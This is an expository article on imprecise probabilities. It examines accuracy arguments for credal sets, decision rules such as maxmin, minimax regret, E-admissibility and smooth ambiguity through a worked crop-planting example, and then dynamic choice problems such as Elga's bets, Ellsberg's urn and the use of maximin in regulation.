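Suppose the credal set scores 0.75 if the coin lands heads. As a single credence in heads goes from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads goes from 0 to 1 without jumps, so some credence must also score 0.75. If the coin lands tails, the set and that credence must tie again, because otherwise the one with the higher score would dominate the other. Every credal set about the coin is therefore exactly as accurate as some single credence, however the coin lands. If the score treats heads and tails alike, the credence that matches the range from 0.05 to 0.95 is 0.5, which Joyce rejects.

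A tie in accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.5 either, so one might conclude that both states are permissible. But nearly everyone thinks that 0.5 is required for a coin known to be fair, and accuracy cannot explain this requirement because the wide set is just as accurate. Schoenfield argues that people who base all norms of belief on accuracy, as Joyce does, therefore have difficulty even permitting credal sets.

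Joyce responds by dropping the assumption that accuracy is always a single number. Two credal sets might then be incomparable in accuracy, much as rain and heads were incomparable for Keynes's walker. Schoenfield replies that considerations of accuracy still could not require the sets Joyce recommends. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, keep numerical scores but drop the condition that a rational agent must expect its own credences to be more accurate than every alternative. They replace it with a weaker condition that credal sets can meet.

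Another approach scores a credal set by the bets that an agent with that set would accept. The agent can err by accepting a bet that loses or by passing up one that wins. An agent with a wide set rarely makes the first error but often makes the second, so her score depends on how much weight each error gets. This approach can reward caution, but someone has to choose the weights, and the facts being bet on don't determine them.

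The remaining option is to deny that accuracy is all that matters. A credence of 0.5 based on 1,000 coin tosses and a credence of 0.5 based on none get the same score on the next toss, so a score for that one prediction can't measure the weight of evidence. Anyone who adopts credal sets because weight matters has a reason other than accuracy. Joyce can't easily take this option, because he holds that rules of evidence matter only as a means to accurate belief.

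## Decision rules for a set of probabilities

An agent with a credal set has many expected utilities for each act, one for every probability function in the set. If one act has a higher expected utility than another under every function, it is the better choice according to nearly all the rules. The rules differ on how to choose when the ranking of the acts depends on which function is used.

Suppose a farmer must plant one of four crops before she knows whether the season will be dry or wet. She accepts only that the probability $p$ of a wet season lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

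| Crop | Utility if dry | Utility if wet | Expected utility at $p = 0.3$ | at $p = 0.5$ | at $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

A is the best crop when $p$ is below 4/7 (about 0.57), and B is best when $p$ is above it. If a forecast narrowed the range of $p$ to between 0.3 and 0.5, A would be best throughout, and every rule that uses the range would pick it.

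With the full range, she could take the midpoint, 0.5, and maximize expected utility, which means choosing A. This satisfies all of Savage's postulates, but nothing in her evidence favours the midpoint, and the midpoint changes if she uses odds instead of probabilities. In odds, her range runs from 3/7 to 7/3, with a midpoint of 29/21. That is a probability of 0.58, at which the best crop is B. Most Bayesians would not defend the midpoint. They would tell her to think until she settles on a probability, but this doesn't help if she has finished thinking and still has a range.

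### Maxmin expected utility

The *maxmin* rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, picks the act with the highest lower expected utility:

$$\underline{E}(a) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P(a)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the credal set and $E_P(a)$ is the expected utility of $a$ under $P$. The lower values of the four crops are 3.6, 2.7, 4 and 3.8, so the farmer plants C. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a rule of this kind in 1951, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms in 1989.

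Maxmin ranks all acts completely and transitively, but it violates *independence*, a relative of the sure-thing principle. Independence requires that an agent who prefers one act to another still prefers it when each is mixed with a third act in the same proportions. The farmer prefers C to A. Suppose she must plant B on half her land. Planting C on the other half gives utilities of 2 and 6.5, with a lower expected utility of 3.35, while planting A there gives 6 and 4.5, with a lower expected utility of 4.95. She now prefers A, because A and B fail in different seasons and each insures against the other's failure.

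Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the independence axiom, which says that mixing two acts with a third doesn't change their ranking, only for third acts that have the same utility in every state and so cannot insure against anything. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Their rule allows the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn because it ranks bets by their lowest probability of winning across the set.

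Critics find the rule almost paranoid, since it seems to assume that the true probability will be whichever is worst for the farmer. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the set in the theorem need not contain every probability the evidence allows, because it reflects the agent's tastes as well as her information. A farmer whose evidence allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7 may act on a range from 0.4 to 0.6, and maxmin then picks A. This is a good defence of maxmin as a description of behaviour, but it is less useful to a farmer who wants advice, because she has to decide how much of the range to ignore before she can apply the rule.

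Maxmin can also rank a tiny guarantee above much better prospects. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, considers bets on a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays a penny for certain plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. Maxmin selects the second bet because of the penny. Without the penny, both bets have a lower expected value of 0, so maxmin ranks them equally, although the first is at least as good whatever the bias and usually much better. Discarding dominated acts before applying maxmin breaks this tie, but maxmin still selects the bet with the penny, because that bet is not dominated.

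### Weighing the worst case against the best

Hurwicz also proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism, which Jean-Yves Jaffray later applied to sets of probabilities. The agent gives a weight $\alpha$ to the worst expected utility and the rest to the best:

$$V(a) = \alpha \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P(a) + (1-\alpha) \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P(a)$$

A is worth $8.4 - 4.8\alpha$, D is worth $6.2 - 2.4\alpha$, and C is always worth 4. The farmer plants A when $\alpha$ is below 11/12 and C when it is above, so she gives up A only if she is extremely pessimistic. At 11/12 the three crops tie.

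This rule still gives a complete ranking and satisfies the restricted form of independence, but it does not require uncertainty aversion. It can therefore represent people who prefer unknown odds, as many do when a gain is unlikely.

An observer cannot tell from the farmer's choices how much of her caution comes from $\alpha$ and how much from her range. A weight of 3/4 on the worst case, with a range from 0.3 to 0.7, gives every crop the same value as maxmin with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 (4.8 for A). Gilboa and Marinacci report that the weighted rule has been surprisingly hard to derive from axioms. One derivation, which tries to identify the set of probabilities from the agent's choices, turned out to allow only weights of 0 and 1 when there are finitely many states.

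One reply is that the farmer can take the range from her evidence, such as a panel of forecasts, so that $\alpha$ measures only her attitude. She still has to choose $\alpha$, but in this case she would plant the same crop for any value below 11/12.

### Minimax regret

The farmer might care less about how badly a crop could do than about how much better she could have done with another. For each probability function, an act's *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best available act. Minimax regret picks the act whose greatest regret is smallest:

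$$R(a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[ \max_b E_P(b) - E_P(a) \right]$$

| Crop | Regret at $p = 0.3$ | Regret at $p = 0.7$ | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B | 5.7 | 0 | 5.7 |
| C | 4.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

So she plants D, which is not the best crop at any probability but is never far behind. Bradley adapted the formula from an older rule that uses no probabilities. The adapted rule keeps independence, because mixing every option with the same third act shrinks all the regrets in proportion. It also sensibly favours the plain bet on heads, which can fall short by at most a penny, over the bet on ten heads, which can fall short by about 69p.

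However, the rule makes the farmer's choice depend on crops she doesn't plant. Suppose the seed merchant runs out of B. The best remaining crop in a wet season is much worse than B, so A's greatest regret falls to 0.4, while D's is 2.2. The farmer then switches from D to A, even though she wasn't going to plant B. Bradley compares her to a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish is off, and asks for steak instead.

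Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational agent who doesn't know the probabilities should aim for robust choices, and that such choices legitimately depend on context. The farmer has some basis for defending her choices this way, since she avoided A because it would have left her far behind B in a wet season, and without B she has much less to lose by choosing A. There is no such reason in the diner's story. But if the farmer cares only about her harvest, it is hard to see why a crop she cannot grow should affect how good A is.

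### Permissible acts

Isaac Levi thinks that an agent with indeterminate probabilities often has no best act, and that a rule should first identify the acts she may choose. Under *E-admissibility*, she may choose an act only if it is best under at least one function in her set:

$$\text{there is a } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ such that } E_P(a) \geq E_P(b) \text{ for every available } b$$

The farmer may plant A or B but not C or D, because for every value of $p$, either A or B is better than both C and D. Levi compares this to belief. Just as an agent should not judge a proposition true if she has ruled it out as impossible, she should not treat an act as choiceworthy if, under each probability she allows, some other act is better.

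*Maximality*, which Peter Walley endorsed, changes the order of the words "some" and "every". It rejects an act only if some one alternative is better under every function. An act $a$ is permissible if

$$\text{there is no available } b \text{ such that } E_P(b) > E_P(a) \text{ for every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

All four crops pass this test. D loses to A when $p$ is below 2/3 and to B when $p$ is above 8/15, but neither A nor B beats D over the whole range.

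Both rules keep independence and give up a complete ranking. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) points out that they become more selective as the credal set shrinks, whereas maxmin usually picks a single act even if the agent is completely ignorant. When there are many acts, Troffaes suggests first rejecting any act whose highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other act. With 100 acts, this takes 200 calculations, compared with 9,900 for checking maximality directly. This first step would not reject any of the farmer's crops.

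Oddly, E-admissibility can rule out an act that it permits in every pairwise choice. The farmer may plant C if the only alternative is A, because C is better when $p$ is above 2/3, and she may also plant C if the only alternative is B. But she may not plant C when all three are available. Maximality avoids this pattern because it compares acts only in pairs, and Bradley counts avoiding it as an advantage of maximality. Levi denies that the pattern is irrational, because choosing C over A commits the farmer only to thinking that C might be better.

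His own complaint is that maximality ignores the size of the differences between acts. If a new variety raised C's utility from 4 to 5.5 in both seasons, C would become the best crop for probabilities between about 0.54 and 0.61, and E-admissibility would then permit it. Maximality permits all four crops both before and after the improvement.

Dutch book arguments do not settle the dispute. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that an agent who follows maxmin, maximality or E-admissibility is safe from a Dutch book as long as she takes a bet only when the rule requires it.

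Bradley treats maximality as a necessary condition for a rational choice and doubts that any rule supplies a sufficient one. The farmer still has to plant something, and Levi allows her to choose the E-admissible crop with the highest lower expected utility, which is A. Like regret, this rule has the drawback that adding an option she doesn't choose can change which of the others she picks. With only A and C on offer, both are E-admissible and C has the higher lower expected utility, so she plants C. Adding B rules out C, so she plants A instead. Levi accepts this too, because he thinks the tie-breaker expresses her other values rather than a further judgement about which crop is better.

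The economist Truman Bewley suggested that an agent should stay with the status quo unless some alternative is better under every function. If the farmer planted B last year, she plants B again. Gilboa and Marinacci think this may describe organizations fairly well, but they report that many people consider it less than rational. In a theory they developed with two colleagues, the farmer has a justified preference only when all the functions in the credal set agree. When the functions disagree and she has to choose, she applies maxmin to the same set. She can then plant C without claiming that C is better than A.

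### Dividing the land

Suppose the farmer can divide her land, and utility is proportional to area. Planting 3/7 of it with A and 4/7 with B gives

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 12 = \tfrac{4}{7} \times 9 \approx 5.14$$

in either season, which is better than C's 4. Planting 2/3 with A and 1/3 with B gives 8 in a dry season and 3 in a wet one, which matches D when it is dry and beats it when it is wet. Both mixtures have a higher expected utility than the crop they replace at every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7, so maximality now rejects C and D as well.

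The two rules agree here for a general reason. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so a mixture can't be better than all its parts under any single probability function. Allowing mixtures therefore doesn't change which crops are E-admissible. But a mixture can do well under every function when each of its parts does well under only some. This can be shown with a game in which the farmer chooses how to divide the land between A and B, and an opponent chooses $p$ to make the result as bad as possible compared with D. If the opponent chooses first, the farmer wins, because at every $p$ at least one of A and B beats D. John von Neumann proved that neither player loses anything by going first in a game like this, where both can choose any point between their extremes. Some division of the land must therefore beat D at every $p$.

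The shape of the credal set matters because the opponent has to be able to choose any average of the functions in it. The two rules would still disagree if the farmer instead took only two probabilities seriously, 0.3 from one forecaster and 0.7 from another. Moving land from B to A raises the expected utility under one forecast and lowers it under the other, so maximality permits every division between A and B. The other rule permits only planting all A or all B, because no other division is best under either forecast. Schervish and colleagues also describe a set that contains all its averages but lacks part of its boundary, and the rules disagree after mixing in that case too.

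If the probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and the farmer can divide her land, she no longer chooses C or D under the other rules either. Under maxmin, she chooses the division that guarantees 5.14. Under minimax regret, she chooses about 68% A and 32% B, which lowers the greatest regret from 2.5 to 1.8.

Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available. Levi replies that if they always were, nobody could face a choice between just two acts, and that they usually are not. Growing two crops, for example, may require two sets of machinery. The farmer could toss a weighted coin instead, but once it lands she will plant a single crop. Troffaes suggests that an act might not count as optimal if a mixture beats it. Bradley sees no reason why a mixture the farmer can't choose should count against D. He seems right, so when mixing is impossible, the case for rejecting D has to rest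 on Levi's claim that a rational choice must be best under some probability.

### Smooth ambiguity

Maxmin uses only the worst function in the set. In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses all of them. The agent gives each function a second-order weight $\mu(P)$, transforms each expected utility by an increasing function $\varphi$, and then takes the average:

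$$V(a) = \sum_P \mu(P)\,\varphi\big(E_P(a)\big)$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with an averaged probability. If $\varphi$ flattens out as it rises, low expected utilities count for more, and the agent is averse to ambiguity. Suppose the farmer gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.7 and uses the square root for $\varphi$:

$$V(\text{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{8.4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3.6} \approx 2.40 \qquad V(\text{D}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{6.2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{3.8} \approx 2.22$$

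A's 2.40 is higher than B's 2.08 and C's 2, so she plants A. Squaring 2.40 gives about 5.75, so the ambiguity lowers A's value to her by only about 0.25 from its average of 6.

A more curved $\varphi$ makes her more cautious. With $\varphi(x) = -\tfrac{1}{\lambda}e^{-\lambda x}$, she plants A if $\lambda$ is below about 0.7, D if it is between 0.7 and 3.5, and C above that. The rule approaches expected utility as $\lambda$ approaches 0, and maxmin over the probability functions with positive weight as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

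The rule keeps a complete ranking but violates independence. It also treats a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds, as many participants in Halevy's urn experiment did. Its main advantage is that it separates the agent's beliefs, described by $\mu$, from her attitude to ambiguity, described by $\varphi$, while maxmin combines the two in one set of probabilities.

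But someone who can't give a probability for a wet season may find it even harder to assign a weight to each possible probability, and Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that the rule requires a lot of information. A defender can answer that rough weights are often enough. With the square root and two possible values of $p$, the farmer would plant A for a wide range of weights around one half. This answer is reasonable when there are a few candidate models, as with John's heart disease calculators, but less so when nobody can list the models.

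### Distance from a reference model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent study agents who have a single model but suspect that it is only approximately right. Such an agent starts from a reference probability function $Q$ and considers every alternative $P$, with a penalty that grows as $P$ moves away from $Q$:

$$V(a) = \min_P \left[ E_P(a) + \theta \sum_s P(s) \log \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)} \right]$$

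The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that determines which false hypothesis a Bayesian settles on when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. A high $\theta$ means the agent trusts her model. Economists call these *multiplier preferences*.

Suppose the farmer's model gives a wet season a probability of 0.5 and $\theta$ is 10. The worst case for A is a wet-season probability of about 0.77, where its expected utility is 2.78 and the penalty adds 1.52, for a total of 4.30. The totals for D, C and B are 4.56, 4 and 3.52, so she plants D. She would plant A if $\theta$ were above about 13, and C if it were below about 4.

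Calculus turns the formula into one without a minimum:

$$V(a) = -\theta \log \sum_s Q(s)\,e^{-u(a,s)/\theta}$$

The farmer ranks the four crops exactly as a risk-averse expected utility maximizer with a credence of 0.5 and utilities of $-e^{-u/\theta}$ would. Choices with known odds can distinguish the two. The farmer's penalty applies to doubts about the model, so she values a gamble with a known even chance of 12 or 0 at 6 but A at only 4.30. The expected utility maximizer would value them equally. The choice of $\theta$ is harder to defend, because it has no obvious connection to the evidence for the model.

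In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed that this rule and maxmin belong to one family, in which the agent can use any suitable penalty. Maxmin is the case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. Rules in this family need only satisfy an even weaker form of independence than maxmin does. Mixing each of two acts with the same constant act may change which one the agent prefers, if the constant makes up so much of the mixture that the uncertain part is small.

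This makes the choice depend on how much is at stake. With $\theta$ at 10, the farmer prefers D for her whole farm, but she would prefer A if she were planting only a tenth of it and all the utilities were a tenth as large. Under expected utility, maxmin and minimax regret, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number never changes the choice.

### Confidence and stakes

The economist Brian Hill bases a decision rule on this dependence on stakes. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence an agent needs in a probability judgement before she may use it. He represents her confidence by a *confidence ranking*, a nested family of sets of probability functions (Hill 2022). The smaller sets reflect her tentative judgements as well as her firm ones, while the largest reflect only the judgements she is surest of.

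For example, the farmer might suspect that the probability of a wet season is between 0.45 and 0.55 but be confident only that it is between 0.3 and 0.7. For a vegetable patch, she uses the narrow range, and maxmin picks A, whose lower expected utility is 5.4. For the whole farm, she uses the wide range, and maxmin picks C. This partly answers the complaint that maxmin is paranoid, since she considers the less likely probabilities only when a mistake would be serious. It also gives her a reason to ignore part of the range in some decisions but not others.

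*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) uses the ranking without maxmin. In its model, an agent has no settled preference if her confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. The farmer would prefer A to C for the vegetable patch but have no settled preference between them for the whole farm, because A is better under some functions in the wide range and worse under others.

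Hill's rule requires the agent to measure the stakes and decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. People may reasonably differ about the required confidence, as they do about how much risk to take. A more serious problem is that large decisions can often be split into small ones. If the farmer decides about her fields one at a time, each choice has low stakes, so she may plant A everywhere, even though she would have rejected that plan for the whole farm. She can prevent this by treating the season's planting as a single decision, provided she knows in advance which choices belong together.

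## Whether these rules hold up over a series of choices

Hill's farmer may plant A everywhere if she decides about her fields one at a time. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues more generally that every rule for credal sets either fails over a series of choices or has some other serious fault.

### Elga's two bets

Someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and describes both in advance. The agent cares only about money. Her probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, and she learns nothing between the bets.

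| | H true | H false | Lower expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |

If she applies maxmin to each bet separately, she refuses both and forgoes a guaranteed $5. An agent with a single credence never refuses both, because it accepts A if its credence in H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4.

Elga's main premise is that a rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets. E-admissibility and maximality don't ensure this, since they make each bet optional. Using the midpoint of the range, 0.45, does ensure it, but the agent must then assign a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga finds it as odd for thin evidence to determine a precise price as for it to determine a precise credence.

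Elga considers three ways of making the second choice depend on the first. Refusing A might narrow her probability range for H to between 0.6 and 0.8, after which she would accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make her more confident of rain. She might instead plan to accept B if she refuses A, or hold that refusing both is irrational although each refusal is permissible alone. Elga answers these last two proposals with the example of Sally, comparing a case where she has refused A with one where she was never offered it. B's possible gains and losses are the same in both cases, and so are her beliefs about H. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case and not in the other.

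In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against maxmin if the agent foresees her own choices. If she accepts A, she will accept B too, because the pair guarantees $5 and A alone could be worth −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing, so under maxmin she should accept A.

Even with foresight, the permissive rules allow her to refuse both bets. Levi accepts this, because he doesn't think she has to use the same probability function in two separate decisions. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, credits Teddy Seidenfeld with another defence, that requiring a sure loss would be a sign of irrationality but allowing one is not. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also hold that Elga assumes too much and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can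 choose reasonably over time. Still, someone who wants advice would presumably like a rule that stops her from giving up a sure $5.

### Paying not to know

Foresight has its own drawback, as Ellsberg's urn shows. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The agent wins $100 if the ball drawn is yellow, and she may choose either red or black as a second winning colour. Before the draw she prefers black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3. Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. After she updates every member of her credal set, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 (if the urn has no yellow balls) to 1 (if it has no black ones), and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

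| Second colour | Lower expected value before the news | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $67 | $0 |

She now prefers red, against her own plan. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain such reversals by treating maxmin as a game against a bookie who picks the worst probability function. A bookie who picks before the draw cannot lower the chance of winning a bet on "black or yellow", which covers 60 balls whatever the mix. A bookie who picks after the news can choose an urn with no black balls, and the agent has in effect switched from the first game to this one.

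An agent who doesn't foresee the reversal can end up with less money whatever colour is drawn. Suppose she can take the bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 to choose the second colour after the news. She pays, intending to choose black, but then chooses red, so she has spent $1 on a bet she could have had for free.

If she does foresee it, she knows she will end up with red, worth $33, if she hears the news, and with black, worth $67, if she chooses without hearing it. She would therefore pay up to about $33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. The agent in White's painted coin example had a similar reason not to look.

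Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use cases like these against all theories that count the usual choices in Ellsberg's problems as rational and explain them as a preference for known odds. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained what it involves. By that test, they argue, an agent who pays to avoid evidence should be as embarrassed as a statistician who declines to look at all the data. They also argue that credal sets should not be called beliefs, because beliefs should change only in response to facts, and choices based on the updated beliefs should agree with earlier plans. Credal sets cannot meet both conditions if the agent makes the usual Ellsberg choices. They think people make those choices out of a habit that serves them well when an opponent can rig the odds.

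Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this is mostly an expression of taste. Anyone who breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, as people who make Ellsberg's choices do, has to give up at least part of either *consequentialism* or *dynamic consistency*. Consequentialism says that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency says that an agent should carry out the plan it judged best.

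Siniscalchi also denies that the agent dislikes information. He thinks she is trading it off against the ability to commit herself. Suppose she has to choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on black alone. Without news she takes the first, worth $33. If she could hear whether the ball is yellow and commit herself in advance, she would take the first bet on hearing "yellow" and the second on hearing "not yellow". This plan wins on black or yellow and is worth $67. If she can't commit herself, she will take the first bet even on hearing "not yellow", which leaves her with $33 again. The news is therefore worth $33 if she can commit herself and nothing if she can't.

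Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the point about commitment. They argue that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes because he cannot argue himself out of a craving, whereas an agent can revise how she thinks about an urn. Siniscalchi answers that a theorist should assume she has already reflected and kept her preferences. That assumption is fair if the aim is to describe her, but someone still deciding whether to adopt maxmin has not finished reflecting and may reasonably count the harm of ignorance against the rule.

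### What each repair gives up

An agent who foresees her later choices picks the best of the plans she will actually follow. In the urn example, she gives up the plan she likes best and sometimes pays to avoid information.

*Resolute choice* means sticking to the plan. The agent chooses black after the news because she planned to, and she has no reason to avoid the news. She gives up consequentialism, which can make her seem influenced by money already spent. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, adapted to this urn, she first decides whether to pay for yellow to be a winning colour. If the price is $30, she pays and plans to choose black, but if it is $40, she does not pay and plans to choose red. If she then hears "not yellow", she faces the same choice in both cases but chooses differently.

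Defenders of resolute choice point out that people who keep their plans often get more of what they want. Elga replies that if Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. In the urn case, the defenders are right by the agent's own judgment beforehand, but when the time comes, she has to choose black even though she thinks red is the better bet.

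Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff remove that conflict by changing how she updates. On hearing "not yellow", she discards the members of her credal set that would overturn her plan, here those with fewer than 15 black balls. The lower probability of black is then 1/3, the same as for red, so she can keep to her plan and choose black. If she had planned to choose red, she would have kept all 61 members after the same news. Her beliefs about the urn therefore depend on what she planned to do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this dependence a distortion. Siniscalchi says it is the whole purpose of the method, though he also has doubts about the method. The method also gives her little guidance, since she has to work out the best plan before she can update.

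Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead require the credal set to contain every function that combines one member's probabilities for the news with another member's probabilities given the news. If the urn has no black balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. If it has no yellow balls, the probability of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Combining the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. With all such combinations included, the probability of red runs from 1/9 to 1, so "black or yellow" has a lower value of 0 and she chooses red from the start. Her plan and her later choice now agree, but she no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. The alternative is to apply the theory only to news that causes no conflict, such as whether the ball is red, but then an agent who has just heard "not yellow" has no advice to follow.

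### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

A similar dispute concerns agents whose preferences leave some options unranked. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *On choosing how to choose* that the classic *money pump* exploits preferences that run in a circle. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will choose B over A, pay a little to swap B for C, and pay again to swap C for A, which she could have had for nothing.

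Incomplete preferences allow a weaker version. Keynes's walker has no preference between a £100 ticket on heads and a ticket on rain, whether the rain ticket pays £100 or £101. Suppose she holds the £101 rain ticket. She may swap it for the heads ticket, since she does not prefer the one she has, and then swap that for the £100 rain ticket. Her prize if it rains is now £1 smaller, though she never acted against a preference.

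The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she earlier turned down. After giving up the £101 ticket, she refuses the £100 one. An agent can always follow this policy if she can always keep what she holds. She needs to remember the options she turned down, but she doesn't need to know what she will be offered later. The policy would also keep an agent who follows maximality from refusing both of Elga's bets. If she refuses A, she turns down the chance to hold both bets and gain $5. Refusing B as well would leave her with nothing, which is worse, so she accepts B.

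Elga could object, as he did about Sally, that past offers make no difference to what the walker cares about now. The objection has less force here than against resolute choice. In the urn example, someone who keeps to the plan chooses black while preferring red. The walker has no preference between the ticket on heads and the £100 ticket on rain, so she can choose based on past offers without going against her preferences. But an observer may then think she prefers the ticket on heads, when she is choosing it only because of what she gave up for it.

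### Choosing a rule in advance

Elga's bets and the money pumps each show an agent doing badly in one particular situation. Pettigrew points out that this is not usually a reason to abandon a tool, because it may do well enough elsewhere. He therefore asks which rule an agent should adopt before she knows what decision she will face, and he answers by applying the rule under examination to that choice.

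Suppose her probability of rain, $r$, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1. It is equally likely to be a ticket on rain or on a dry day, and its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $1. If she waits for the offer and then applies maxmin, she buys at any price below $0.30. The expected gain from buying at any price below $x$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\int_0^x (r-t)\,dt + \int_0^x (1-r-t)\,dt\right] = \frac{x-x^2}{2}$$

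which does not depend on $r$. It is 0.105 for a cut-off of $0.30 and 0.125 for a cut-off of $0.50. If she applies maxmin in advance to the choice of a cut-off, she should therefore buy just as an agent with a credence of 0.5 would, and not as maxmin requires once the ticket is in front of her.

Pettigrew (2023) reports the same kind of result for a probability range from 0.1 to 0.3, when the agent may face any choice between two acts with two states. Maxmin then ranks expected utility at the midpoint above itself, whereas expected utility always recommends itself. He argues that a theory that forbids its own use cannot be correct, since following the true account of rationality could never be irrational. Passing this test of self-recommendation proves little, however, because plain maximin passes it when the worst case is equally bad whichever rule the agent adopts.

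In a later paper, *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) soften the charge. They conclude that popular rules for imprecise probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require the agent to coordinate her choices as an expected utility maximizer would. In the ticket example, E-admissibility and maximality let her buy or refuse at any price between $0.30 and $0.70. If she tosses a coin each time the price falls in that range, her expected gain is 0.105, so both rules reject that policy in advance. They let her act as if the probability of rain were 0.5, or 0.4, provided she uses the same probability throughout. Maxmin, however, requires her to refuse at a price of $0.40, so she could follow the better policy only by resolute choice.

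The calculation also assumed precise probabilities for the decisions she might face. Suppose instead that she has no idea whether the ticket will be on rain or on a dry day. The worst case for any cut-off is then a ticket on the less likely weather, which has a probability of 0.3. A cut-off of $0.30 guarantees an expected gain of 0.045, while one of $0.50 guarantees only 0.025, so applying maxmin to the choice of cut-off does favour using maxmin for the individual decisions.

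## Robust plans and simple rules

The rules for credal sets need at least a range of probabilities. When nobody can defend even a range, an agent can use procedures that don't assign probabilities to states. Some compare plans across many possible futures, and others deliberately ignore most of the available information.

### Maximin in regulation

*Maximin* picks the act with the best worst outcome. In the umbrella example, it favours taking the umbrella (worst outcome 6) over leaving it (worst outcome 0). Unlike maxmin expected utility, it needs only a list of outcomes and a ranking of them.

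The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where the agent has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for anything above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the alternatives. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, gives the example of a choice between two options. Under the first, somebody will either give you $100 or shoot you. Under the second, he will either give you $50 or slap your wrist. If they had no idea of the odds, most people would surely choose the second. In 2006 Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend precautions against climate change and genetically modified crops.

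Sunstein thinks these conditions make the rule almost trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Real precautions cost far more. If governments applied maximin to climate change, they would cut emissions so fast that energy prices and poverty would probably rise. Regulators cannot claim to care little about such losses, so Rawls's second condition fails in many of the cases where they need advice. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening, all of them expensive to remove. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

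Economists have objected since the 1970s that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because under that rule a one-in-a-million chance of disaster could outweigh almost certain prosperity. Sunstein replies that this objection relies on a probability that, by assumption, the agent doesn't have. His reply works when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, but he thinks regulators are rarely in that position. He accepts that a version of the objection could succeed if regulators know that the probability of a disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%.

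Maximin also needs a judgement about which outcomes to include. Gardiner considers only "realistic" threats, which brings back a rough judgement of probability. Roser made the same point about planning for the worst. Such judgements can become outdated. Sunstein thinks genetically modified crops already look like a dated example of a possible catastrophe.

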